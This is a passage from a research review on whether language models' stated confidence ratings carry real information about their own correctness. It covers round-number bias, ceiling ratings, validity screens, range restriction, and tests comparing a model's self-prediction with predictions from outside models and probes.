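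Unusual scales weakened the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, where about a fifth of the whole numbers are multiples of five, 76.8 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, down from 94.2 percent on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 percent of each model's replies were well outside the range. The preference also persisted under random sampling, with 88.1 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings on general knowledge questions still multiples of five at a temperature of 1.

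Dai and Wang examined token probabilities in two open model families and found that more than 90 percent of the probability at the point of rating went to multiples of five. They suggest that models prefer these numbers because they are common in training text. Later training can have a similar effect if nearly all of its examples carry the same rating.

They recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All seven models they compared did better on it than on a scale from 0 to 100. Their main metric, the M-ratio, is meant to measure how much of the available information about correctness the ratings capture. It was higher on the 0-to-20 scale than on the 0-to-100 scale, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's LLaMA-4 Maverick. On a 60-to-100 scale, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69.

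These changes are hard to interpret because the study's simplified formula counts a rating as high if it is above a fixed point on the scale, such as nine tenths of the way up. A rating of 95 is above that point on a scale from 0 to 100 but below it on a scale from 60 to 100, where it is seven eighths of the way up. A model that rated everything 95 would therefore cross the cut-off when the scale changed, even though its ratings were no more or less informative. The crowding at the top and the out-of-range replies don't depend on this formula, so they are better evidence of a habit.

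### Small models that nearly always say 95

The strongest evidence for the fixed-response view comes from small models. Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions at temperature zero. The predictions were registered in advance, and the table gives the outcome of each.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | On average, more than 60% of number ratings are 95 or higher | Confirmed: 91.7%, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% |
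| H2 | At least four of the seven models fail the validity screen on number ratings | Confirmed: all seven failed |
| H3 | Involved a model without instruction training | Dropped before registration, because that model gave no ratings |
| H4 | At least two of the failing models stop failing when they use ten verbal labels | Not confirmed: none did |
| H5 | Token probability explains less than 20% of the variance in ratings | Confirmed: the median for number ratings was 6% |

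In the H1 result, the models gave nine answers in ten a rating of 95 or more, but they got only between 59 and 76 percent of the questions right, so the ratings can't be a fair description of their knowledge. Two of the models never gave a rating below 50 in more than 500 attempts.

H2 is weaker evidence than it looks. The screen classes each rating as high or low, with the boundary at 50, and fails a model if more than 95 percent of its ratings fall in one class. A model that gave 99 to every right answer and 60 to every wrong one would fail despite a perfect AUROC of 1. The actual AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, which is poor but better than chance. Cacioli points out that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only through the few answers rated below the ceiling, and that a system can't act on a signal that is identical for nearly all inputs.

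The test of H4 failed for a different reason. The prompt with verbal labels stopped most of the models from answering the questions properly. Five of the seven got fewer than 5 percent right, and the other two gave usable replies less than a third of the time. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether labels produce better ratings than numbers. H5 almost follows from H1, because when ratings hardly vary, there is little variation to predict.

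The seven models' average rating for a question had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty, a relationship that was barely detectable in each model's ratings alone. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models have information about each question that is mostly lost when they state a number. But this difficulty was common to the group, so the correlation is not evidence of self-knowledge.

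The study used one short prompt for numerical ratings and one set of trivia questions, and Cacioli limits the conclusion to how these models respond by default. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar ceiling in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, where 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. But when wrong answers lost points and the models could pass, they passed on 26.8 percent of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. The models therefore treated some of these questions differently from others, but their passes hardly matched their ratings, and this disagreement between formats needs a separate explanation.

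Larger models' ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. Kumaran found that the ratings of Kimi K2 Think, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, barely varied on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions.

### Changing what the rating is about

If a model's self-rating is a fixed response, it should stay about the same when the material being rated changes. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in two models that work with both images and text by hiding growing portions of each model's written reasoning before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as the researchers hid up to 75 percent of the reasoning, but returned to its original level or went higher when they hid all of it. The reasoning evidently contributed little to the ratings. The models could still see the question, though, so the ratings may have been based on that instead.

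*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen2.5-3B in which researchers replaced wrong answers with the true ones or, in control tests, with other wrong answers or unrelated phrases. They concluded that the parts of the model that produce the rating respond to the answer it has given but are largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. The rating can change with the answer, so it is not strictly a fixed response. But a rating that changes for reasons unrelated to truth is no more useful for finding errors than a constant one.

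These results differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that ratings in Gemma 3 27B depend partly on a stored assessment of the answer. Gemma 3 27B is about nine times the size of Qwen2.5-3B, and its ratings were more spread out.

### Validity scales from clinical questionnaires

Some people answer questionnaires by habit, for example by agreeing with every statement or denying every fault. Clinical questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory therefore include validity scales, which clinicians check before they interpret anything else.

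In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) built similar scales for language models, using 524 items and 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six indices, named after their clinical counterparts, summarize the models' keep-or-withdraw decisions and bets in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*.

| Index | What it measures | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps | 0.95 or higher |
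| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on | No threshold |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | 0.50 or higher |
| Fp | Share of right answers that it withdraws | 0.50 or higher |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers that it withdraws | Above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of its commoner choice, keep or withdraw | No threshold |

Four models crossed at least one threshold: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Cacioli calculated, for each model, the correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being right. The correlation averaged −0.20 in these four models and 0.18 in the other 16.

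The average correlation of −0.20 is misleading because it comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was −0.80. The other three models were at −0.03, 0.00 and 0.05. Those three fit the fixed-response view well, since whether they kept an answer was almost unrelated to whether it was right. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit it, because its choices were closely tied to correctness, but in the wrong direction. It tended to keep wrong answers and withdraw right ones, so a user could predict its errors well by reversing its choices. It also often bet on answers that it had just withdrawn. A model that misread the instruction to keep or withdraw could produce this pattern.

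The index L shows most clearly why reliability isn't enough. Its Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.92 across the battery's six groups of tasks. Models that held on to their wrong answers in one group tended to do so in the others. K was even more consistent, at 0.95. Both indices measure a habit of standing by errors, about as reliably as a good questionnaire measures a personality trait. A researcher who saw only the consistency could easily mistake this habit for stable self-knowledge.

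Training seems to shape this habit. Qwen 80B Think, which writes out its reasoning, kept 97 percent of its wrong answers, while the Instruct version of the same model kept 78 percent.

### Problems with the screen

Cacioli tested the thresholds on eight simulated response patterns. One kept 80 percent of its answers at random, whether they were right or wrong, and passed as valid. Cacioli accepts this result, arguing that the screen is meant to catch extreme habits and that the correlation between keeping an answer and being right would expose a random pattern. But the pass was also partly luck. In random data, the RBS index is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below zero, and any value above zero counts as invalid, so the same simulated model could pass on one run and fail on the next.

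Real models can be just as close to the cutoff. Gemma 1B failed because its RBS was 0.028. In the later version of the screen, which Cacioli used on the small models, a model fails on RBS only if the value is above 0.05, so Gemma 1B would not have failed on that measure.

Some of the indices also overlap by definition. The share of wrong answers that a model withdraws is 1 − L, so RBS is Fp − (1 − L). F and Fp correlate at 0.99, partly because the answers that most models keep are usually right. Cacioli reports that two dimensions account for 94.6 percent of the variance in the six indices and takes this as support for the clinical framework, but the overlapping definitions would raise that percentage however the models behaved.

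The comparison between valid and invalid models has the same problem. A model with an RBS above zero withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones, so the correlation between keeping an answer and its being right must be negative. Three of the four invalid models had an RBS above zero. Cacioli presents the correlation as independent of the indices, but for these three models its sign follows from the RBS.

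The average correlation in the valid models is small, at 0.18. The correlation was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 models, so most of them have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and keeps 90 of them. A correlation of 0.18 would mean that it keeps about 93 percent of its right answers and 79 percent of its wrong ones, so a user who trusted every answer it kept would still accept most of its errors.

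*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) gives the screen some support. It compared the screen's classifications with performance in selective prediction, where a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Cacioli reports an average AUROC of 0.357 for invalid models and 0.624 for valid ones. A fixed response would score 0.5, so the much lower average for invalid models suggests that some of them were more confident when wrong than when right. At least one of the small models that failed the screen on trivia had an AUROC of 0.68, above the average for valid models in this study. The screen is useful for finding models whose ratings need a closer look, but a model that fails it may still give informative ratings.

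### Confidence as a trait of the model

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, argues that language models, like people, differ in how confident they usually sound, whatever the topic. Six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. They had to match the answers to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and rate their confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

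The models' usual confidence had little to do with their accuracy. When Lee gave them no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent of the matches right with an average confidence of 67 percent. DeepSeek V4 got 23 percent right, below the one third expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88 percent.

The next table covers all four versions of the matching task. A positive correlation means a model was more confident when it was right.

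| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |

Average confidence differed by up to 26 points between models, while a single model's ratings for right and wrong answers were much closer together. Only Claude Fable 5 had a clearly positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and its correlation of 0.12 amounts to a difference of roughly 2.5 points between its right and wrong answers. In this study, a rating was therefore a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

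However, Lee's 3,225 ratings came from models repeatedly rating the same three texts, one of which was chosen because it sounds older than its author. If a model consistently misjudged that text and was slightly more confident about it than about the others, its correlation would be negative, and thousands of repetitions wouldn't make this more informative. The three matches in a session also depended on one another, so the significance tests for these correlations overstate the evidence. Lee acknowledges both problems and calls the work a case study, which shows that confidence can behave like a trait of the model but not how often it does.

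### Range restriction

Range restriction could also explain DeepSeek V4's correlation of 0.02. Its ratings had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, which left little variation to correlate with any other measure.

Suppose that confidence has a correlation *r* of 0.50 with being right across a wide mixture of questions. A researcher then uses only questions that produce similar levels of confidence, so that the standard deviation of the ratings falls to a fraction *u* of what it was. If the underlying relationship stays the same, the correlation becomes approximately

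r(narrow) = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With *u* at one third, it falls from 0.50 to 0.19, although the model is as good at judging its own answers as before. (The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, so it is only a rough guide when answers are simply right or wrong.)

A low correlation between ratings and accuracy on a set of similar questions may only show that the questions were similar in difficulty. People who think ratings track knowledge can therefore reasonably dispute some of the evidence against their view. To test self-knowledge fairly, researchers need questions ranging from ones the model always gets right to ones it can't answer.

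The reply is much weaker when the ratings stay nearly the same across varied questions. The small models in Cacioli's trivia study got between a quarter and two fifths of their answers wrong, and DeepSeek V4 got most of its matches wrong when it had no information about the texts. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones could have rated them differently. In these cases the narrow range of ratings is part of the alleged fixed response, so it can't explain away the low correlation.

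A narrow range doesn't always destroy information. If a model rescaled its ratings linearly from 0–100 to 90–100, every correlation would stay the same. Information is lost when the model rounds different estimates to the same number, or when the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from random variation. Lee notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings were almost as bunched as DeepSeek V4's but still had a detectable correlation with correctness, in the wrong direction. DeepSeek V4's narrow range limited what the study could detect, but it doesn't establish whether the ratings contained information about correctness.

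### Models from the autumn of 2026

Recent models often still give high, round ratings, but the best of them no longer fit the fixed-response view well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions from TriviaQA, the dataset Cacioli used. Their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 for the small models. The prompts differed between the studies, and because Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, the exact figures could easily change with another sample. Even so, ratings that carried almost no information about the question would be very unlikely to separate correct from incorrect answers this well.

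Meyer and colleagues also found that automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong, for instance because a name appeared in a slightly different form. If a model rates such an answer at 99, it looks overconfident. With so few real errors, a handful of marking mistakes can make good ratings look much worse, and the problem grows as models become more accurate.

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They gave twelve models satellite data and asked them 226 questions about changes on the ground, such as whether a forest had shrunk. Each model attempted every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows results for six of the models and excludes attempts in which they declined to answer.

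| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Share of ratings at 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 36.4% |

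Lee's claim about confidence as a trait also holds here, on a much broader set of questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated its wrong answers higher than Claude Opus 5.5 rated its right ones. A user who accepted only answers rated 0.9 or higher from either model would accept most of Gemini's errors and reject nearly all of Opus's correct answers.

But a model can have a habitual level of confidence and still tend to rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones. All twelve models had AUROCs above 0.5, from 0.63 to 0.85. GPT-6.1 Sol's average ratings for right and wrong answers were both high and only 0.09 apart, yet its ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones as reliably as Opus's did. Gemini 3 Flash is closer to a fixed response, since nine in ten of its ratings were 0.9 or higher and its averages for right and wrong answers were only 0.04 apart.

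*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models were overconfident on a test with images, by as much as 59.6 percentage points, but answers with higher ratings were generally more accurate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol overestimated their accuracy by 18 and 16 points when they looked for false statements in text. Their confidence still separated right judgements from wrong ones better than chance for every type of error, but not always well enough to be useful. On one type, fewer than half of Luna's judgements were right at every level of confidence from 55 to 95 percent.

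Recent models also still tend to give round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that both GPT-6 models often gave probabilities exactly on calibration bin boundaries, which are round numbers. GPT-6 Sol's probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.87 when it reasoned before answering and 0.78 when it didn't, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the difference could be chance.

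The satellite results need careful interpretation because the models were rating analyses they had just carried out with software, not facts they had recalled. A model that runs into missing data or cloudy images has an obvious reason to lower its rating. All twelve models were also less confident on questions that required mapping changes from the images, where they made more mistakes, than on questions they could answer by calculation. A model could therefore get part of its AUROC by recognizing the harder kind of question.

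## The case that self-ratings reflect the question and not the model

Some questions are hard for nearly every language model. A model that recognizes them can correctly give itself low ratings on them without knowing anything about itself, just as an experienced teacher can predict which exam questions a new class will get wrong. On this view, self-ratings carry information about the question rather than the model, and another model could supply it just as well.

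Ratings that reflect only the general difficulty of a question can still help a user decide which answers to check, but they are misleading when a model has unusual gaps. If its training data left out a subject that other models handle well, the questions will look easy and its ratings will be too high on the answers that need checking. Such ratings are also little help in choosing between two models, since both will give low ratings on the same questions.

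Either explanation could produce a high AUROC, so researchers need the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. Here they must show that a model's ratings track its own success and not merely the success of models in general.

### One model's uncertainty and other models' errors

A model's uncertainty about a question overlaps heavily with how often other models get it wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight models 500 problems from each of two maths collections. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong, then checked whether the model's signs of uncertainty predicted that difficulty.

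The strongest signs of difficulty came from the model's behavior. When the researchers reworded a problem in seven ways, the inconsistency of the model's answers correlated with difficulty at 0.56 in one collection and 0.53 in the other. The length of its solution correlated about as strongly. Uncertainty in its token probabilities had much weaker correlations, 0.26 and 0.24, and the ratings the model gave when asked fell in between.

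These correlations mostly held when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved. Inconsistency still had an average correlation of 0.49 with other models' failures. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because a model can solve a problem by a narrow margin, and narrow margins are more common on hard problems. A model that detected its own margin would therefore produce the same pattern.

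Difficulty also depends on which models are answering. When the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 in one collection but only 0.52 in the other. Any control for "general" difficulty therefore partly controls for how difficult the questions were for a particular set of models.

### Testing a model against an outsider

A direct test is to compare how well a model predicts its own success with how well another model predicts it. If ratings reflect only the question, both models should predict equally well, but if the first has access to its own knowledge, it should predict better.

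A test of self-knowledge has to compare two models in both directions. If model A predicts its own successes better than model B predicts them, A might just be a better judge of questions, in which case it will also predict B's successes better than B does. If both models had self-knowledge, each would predict its own successes better than the other does. A model predicting another model's successes also needs information about that model, so researchers usually train both predictors on the same record of the predicted model's right and wrong answers.

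In an early version of this test, Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK) outputs from two models and found that each had a small advantage in predicting its own knowledge. Most later studies of larger models have not found this advantage.

### Predictors trained on other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the fullest version of the test, with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They collected the models' answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and had a separate model mark them against the answer key. Then they trained models on about 10,000 marked examples to predict "yes" or "no" for whether a given model's answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. They gave these predictors both the question and the answer in one condition, and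 only the question in the other.

The table shows the results for the two largest models.

| Predictor | Model it predicts | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Qwen scored 83.5 percent on the exam and Llama scored 78.3 percent, so Qwen more often had the right answer to check Llama's against. A model can therefore rate a finished answer accurately by checking it, without relying on self-knowledge or the question's general difficulty.

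This advantage disappears in the question-only condition. Qwen had an edge of 0.031 on itself, but Llama had none. On average, the two models predicted themselves with an AUROC of 0.755 and each other with 0.743. The paper's two pairs of smaller models had average edges of 0.009 and 0.005. All three average differences favour self-prediction, but with about 3,500 test questions, each could easily be chance, and an edge this small would be of little practical use anyway.

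Training might have hidden self-knowledge that the models had before, so the researchers also tested five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, with an AUROC of 0.794 for its own correctness and between 0.819 and 0.844 for the others'. Only Mistral-7B predicted itself better than it predicted any other model, but the other four all predicted Mistral-7B better than it predicted itself.

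If difficulty is mostly shared, other models' records should help predict how a model nobody has tested before will do. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, then used it to predict whether answers from Phi-3-mini, a model outside that group, were correct. It achieved an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. This means that much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong is the same across models. It doesn't mean that a model's own record is worthless, because the general predictor had about eight times as many training examples.

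### Removing shared difficulty from a correlation

Researchers can also take ordinary self-ratings and remove the part that general difficulty explains. The usual tool is a partial correlation, the kind Ackerman used in the Delegate Game, with other models' success as the control. Let *x* be a model's rating of each question, *y* its success on the question, and *z* the share of other models that got it right. Then

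r(xy without z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) ÷ √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose two models' ratings each have a correlation of 0.36 with their own success. Both models' success has a correlation of 0.60 with the success of other models. The first model's ratings also have a correlation of 0.60 with other models' success. Its partial correlation is

(0.36 − 0.60 × 0.60) ÷ √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0

Its ratings predict its errors only because they follow general difficulty. The other model's ratings have a correlation of only 0.20 with other models' success, so its partial correlation is

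(0.36 − 0.20 × 0.60) ÷ √(0.96 × 0.64) = 0.31

Most of its ratings' predictive power comes from something that general difficulty leaves out. The two models' ratings looked equally good before the adjustment.

The adjustment depends on how accurately *z* measures difficulty. If *z* comes from only a few other models and has a reliability of 0.70, both of its correlations in the first case shrink from 0.60 to 0.50, by the formula for unreliable measures. The partial correlation is then 0.14 instead of 0, so a model with no self-knowledge appears to have some.

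The adjustment can also remove too much. A model may correctly rate itself as knowing the capital of France, but nearly every other model knows it too, so the adjustment attributes the rating to difficulty shared across models. A partial correlation of zero therefore means that the ratings contain nothing specific to the model, but it doesn't show that the model produced them by judging the question's difficulty instead of its own knowledge.

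Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested four models on nine sets of tasks, from exam questions to programming. To control for difficulty, they compared each model's right and wrong answers only between items on which the other three models had the same success rate. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of about 0.74, which is strong evidence that ratings are not *only* a judgement of difficulty.

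This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the success rate of three models can take only four values, so questions with the same rate can still differ a good deal in difficulty. The models also rated their answers after giving them, so an outsider reading those answers might have spotted the same mistakes.

The same study does show that models have some failures specific to them, which self-ratings could reflect. Its main method estimates confidence by looking up how often a model succeeded on similar past tasks. When the researchers substituted another model's record on the same tasks, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets.

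### Knowledge of language

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, avoided this complication by comparing a model's answers with the probabilities it gives to sentences, which depend only on the model and which researchers can read directly. They showed the model a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one and asked which was better English. If the model has access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

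Song and colleagues did this with 21 open models. Their most important control was for similarity, because a model's replies could match its own probabilities better than another model's simply because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore included sets of models that share the same design and differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Models in the same set have nearly the same knowledge, so comparing them with each other is the fairest test.

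The researchers used 294 pairs of sentences on which the models were not close to unanimous. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched its twin's, and the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers adjusted for similarity, replies matched the probabilities of other models, both in the same family and unrelated, slightly better than the model's own, by about 0.05.

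The result was the same when the models had to choose the more likely next word, even in nonsense text where neither word was correct. Shared knowledge of the right answer couldn't make two models agree on that text, so a real self-knowledge effect should have been easier to see.

The models in this study chose between sentences rather than rating their confidence, and the researchers say larger commercial models might do better. But the study sets a standard that most tests of self-ratings don't meet, because those tests compare models from different companies that differ in many ways at once.

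### Descriptions of the self and of AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested a wider range of self-descriptions. It measured how twelve models from six companies behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The models then predicted their own rates in different situations. One evaluation measured accuracy in different exam subjects, so it closely resembles the topic ratings in *LADDER*.

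The researchers used two controls. They asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and they checked how well other models' predictions about *themselves* matched that model's behavior. The table gives the correlation of each source with the model's measured behavior.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy by exam subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
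| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions improved the models' predictions a lot, but asking the models about themselves did not. Averaging several predictions cancels out some of their random error, which gives the averages in the last two rows an unfair advantage. In a fairer comparison, which matches one model's predictions with one model's behavior, predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the behavior of the model that made them and 0.25 with that of other models.

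Blandfort and Pawar also calculated partial correlations, controlling for other models' average behavior. For self-descriptions made without the test questions, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. For predictions made after seeing the questions, it was 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Some of this second correlation may reflect self-knowledge, but it can also arise when a model's predictions draw on something in the questions that the other models' average does not capture.

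The largest models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no sign of knowing themselves better than smaller ones did. The word "you" did change the answers in one respect, by making them more flattering. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior and higher exam scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The study's weakest evidence happens to concern exam subjects, the part closest to self-ratings of knowledge. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model, using

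specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average ÷ highest correlation that measurement noise allows)²

The share was only about 0.04 for exam subjects, because the same subjects are hard for different models. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have done barely better than one that knew only which subjects are generally hard. The share was as high as 0.97 in evaluations of how models follow company policies, where the lack of self-specific predictions is much harder to explain away.

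### Evidence that models know themselves better than outsiders do

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result on the other side in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers the models would give, without letting them write the answers out. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether its reply would be an odd or an even number. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained other models on the same kind of examples about that model.

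Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, predicted Llama's only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one model being better at the task. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

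After this training, Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to answer some prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

This is good evidence that models have some access to themselves, but the finding may not extend to ratings of knowledge. To predict the second letter of its reply, a model can work out the reply internally and read off the letter, a process the researchers call self-simulation. But working out the reply isn't enough to tell whether it is *true*. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared for longer outputs and for some other kinds of behavior. In predicting whether a user's hint or objection would sway Llama,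 Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Before training, the models did little better than guessing the most common answer.

Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for similarity between the models. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data, so GPT-4o may have imitated Llama poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A model nearly identical to Llama might have done much better.

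More recent studies that compare models with outsiders also disagree with each other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. All the outsiders came from different model families, so the objection about similarity applies too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

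### Questions on which models disagree

The strongest reply to the negative results is that most of these tests were unlikely to detect self-knowledge about correctness even if it existed. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the maths problems.

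The researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. A self-probe used the target's own activations at the end of the question, before the target began to answer. An external probe used another model's activations on the same question to predict the target's success. On the full sets of questions, the self-probes had no consistent advantage over the external probes, which matches the findings of Xiao and colleagues.

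Ashuach and colleagues describe a model's activations as having two parts. The public part contains features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its topic and the people it mentions. The private part reflects what happens inside that particular model, such as whether it has recalled the fact.

When two models tend to get the same questions right, comparing a self-probe with an external probe can hide a private signal. Suppose that an external probe of Llama picks up Llama's private signal of whether it can recall a fact, and predicts Llama's own successes perfectly. If Llama and Qwen are both right or both wrong on 80 percent of the questions, the probe will also be right about Qwen 80 percent of the time, even though it contains nothing about what Qwen knows. A self-probe of Qwen could pick up a real private signal and still be right no more often.

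The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Llama's private signal doesn't help on these questions because it always points the wrong way.

The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and restricted only the test to this subset. Within the subset, Qwen is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so an external probe retrained on it could learn to predict Qwen's success by detecting that Llama was about to fail. It would then score highly without any information about Qwen.

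On factual questions, the self-probes now did better for all three models on all three datasets. Their advantage was about 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a fourth, larger model as an additional outsider, the differences in AUROC were only about 0.015 to 0.034.

The self-probes also performed poorly in absolute terms. The reported figures imply AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed trivia questions, averaged over the models' layers. For Gemma, the self-probe's advantage over the external probe reached 0.08 at the best single layer. This signal is faint even for disputed questions, which are hard for any method to predict because the set excludes clearly easy and clearly hard questions.

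The test also makes external probes score lower than they would if they had learned only the public features. A probe that has picked up Llama's private signal is misled by it on the disputed questions, so part of the gap reflects the probe's mistakes and not the target's self-knowledge. This makes the gap a weaker measure of how much a model's own activations add. It doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because the probe can be misled this way only if Llama has a private signal.

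On the maths problems, the self-probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed. On the easier of the two problem sets, the external probes usually did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. A plausible explanation is that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which every model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what the particular model learned. The self-probes' advantage on factual questions was absent in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

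When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes of the target model's activations kept between 54 and 75 percent of their above-chance performance. Much of the probes' ability to predict whether a model will answer correctly therefore seems to come from what the question is about.

### From activations to stated ratings

Probes are trained on thousands of marked answers, so they can find a private signal that the model's ratings may not reflect. Kumaran and colleagues' work on stored confidence suggests that ratings do draw on an internal assessment of the answer, but that assessment could consist mostly of public information.

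The disagreement test would also work on stated ratings. Researchers could take two models' ratings of questions that only one of them got right, and convert each model's ratings to ranks so that a generally confident model has no advantage. If ratings reflect only the question, the difference between the two models' ranks should be about the same whichever model was right. If they also reflect self-knowledge, each model should rank a question higher, relative to the other model, when it answered correctly.

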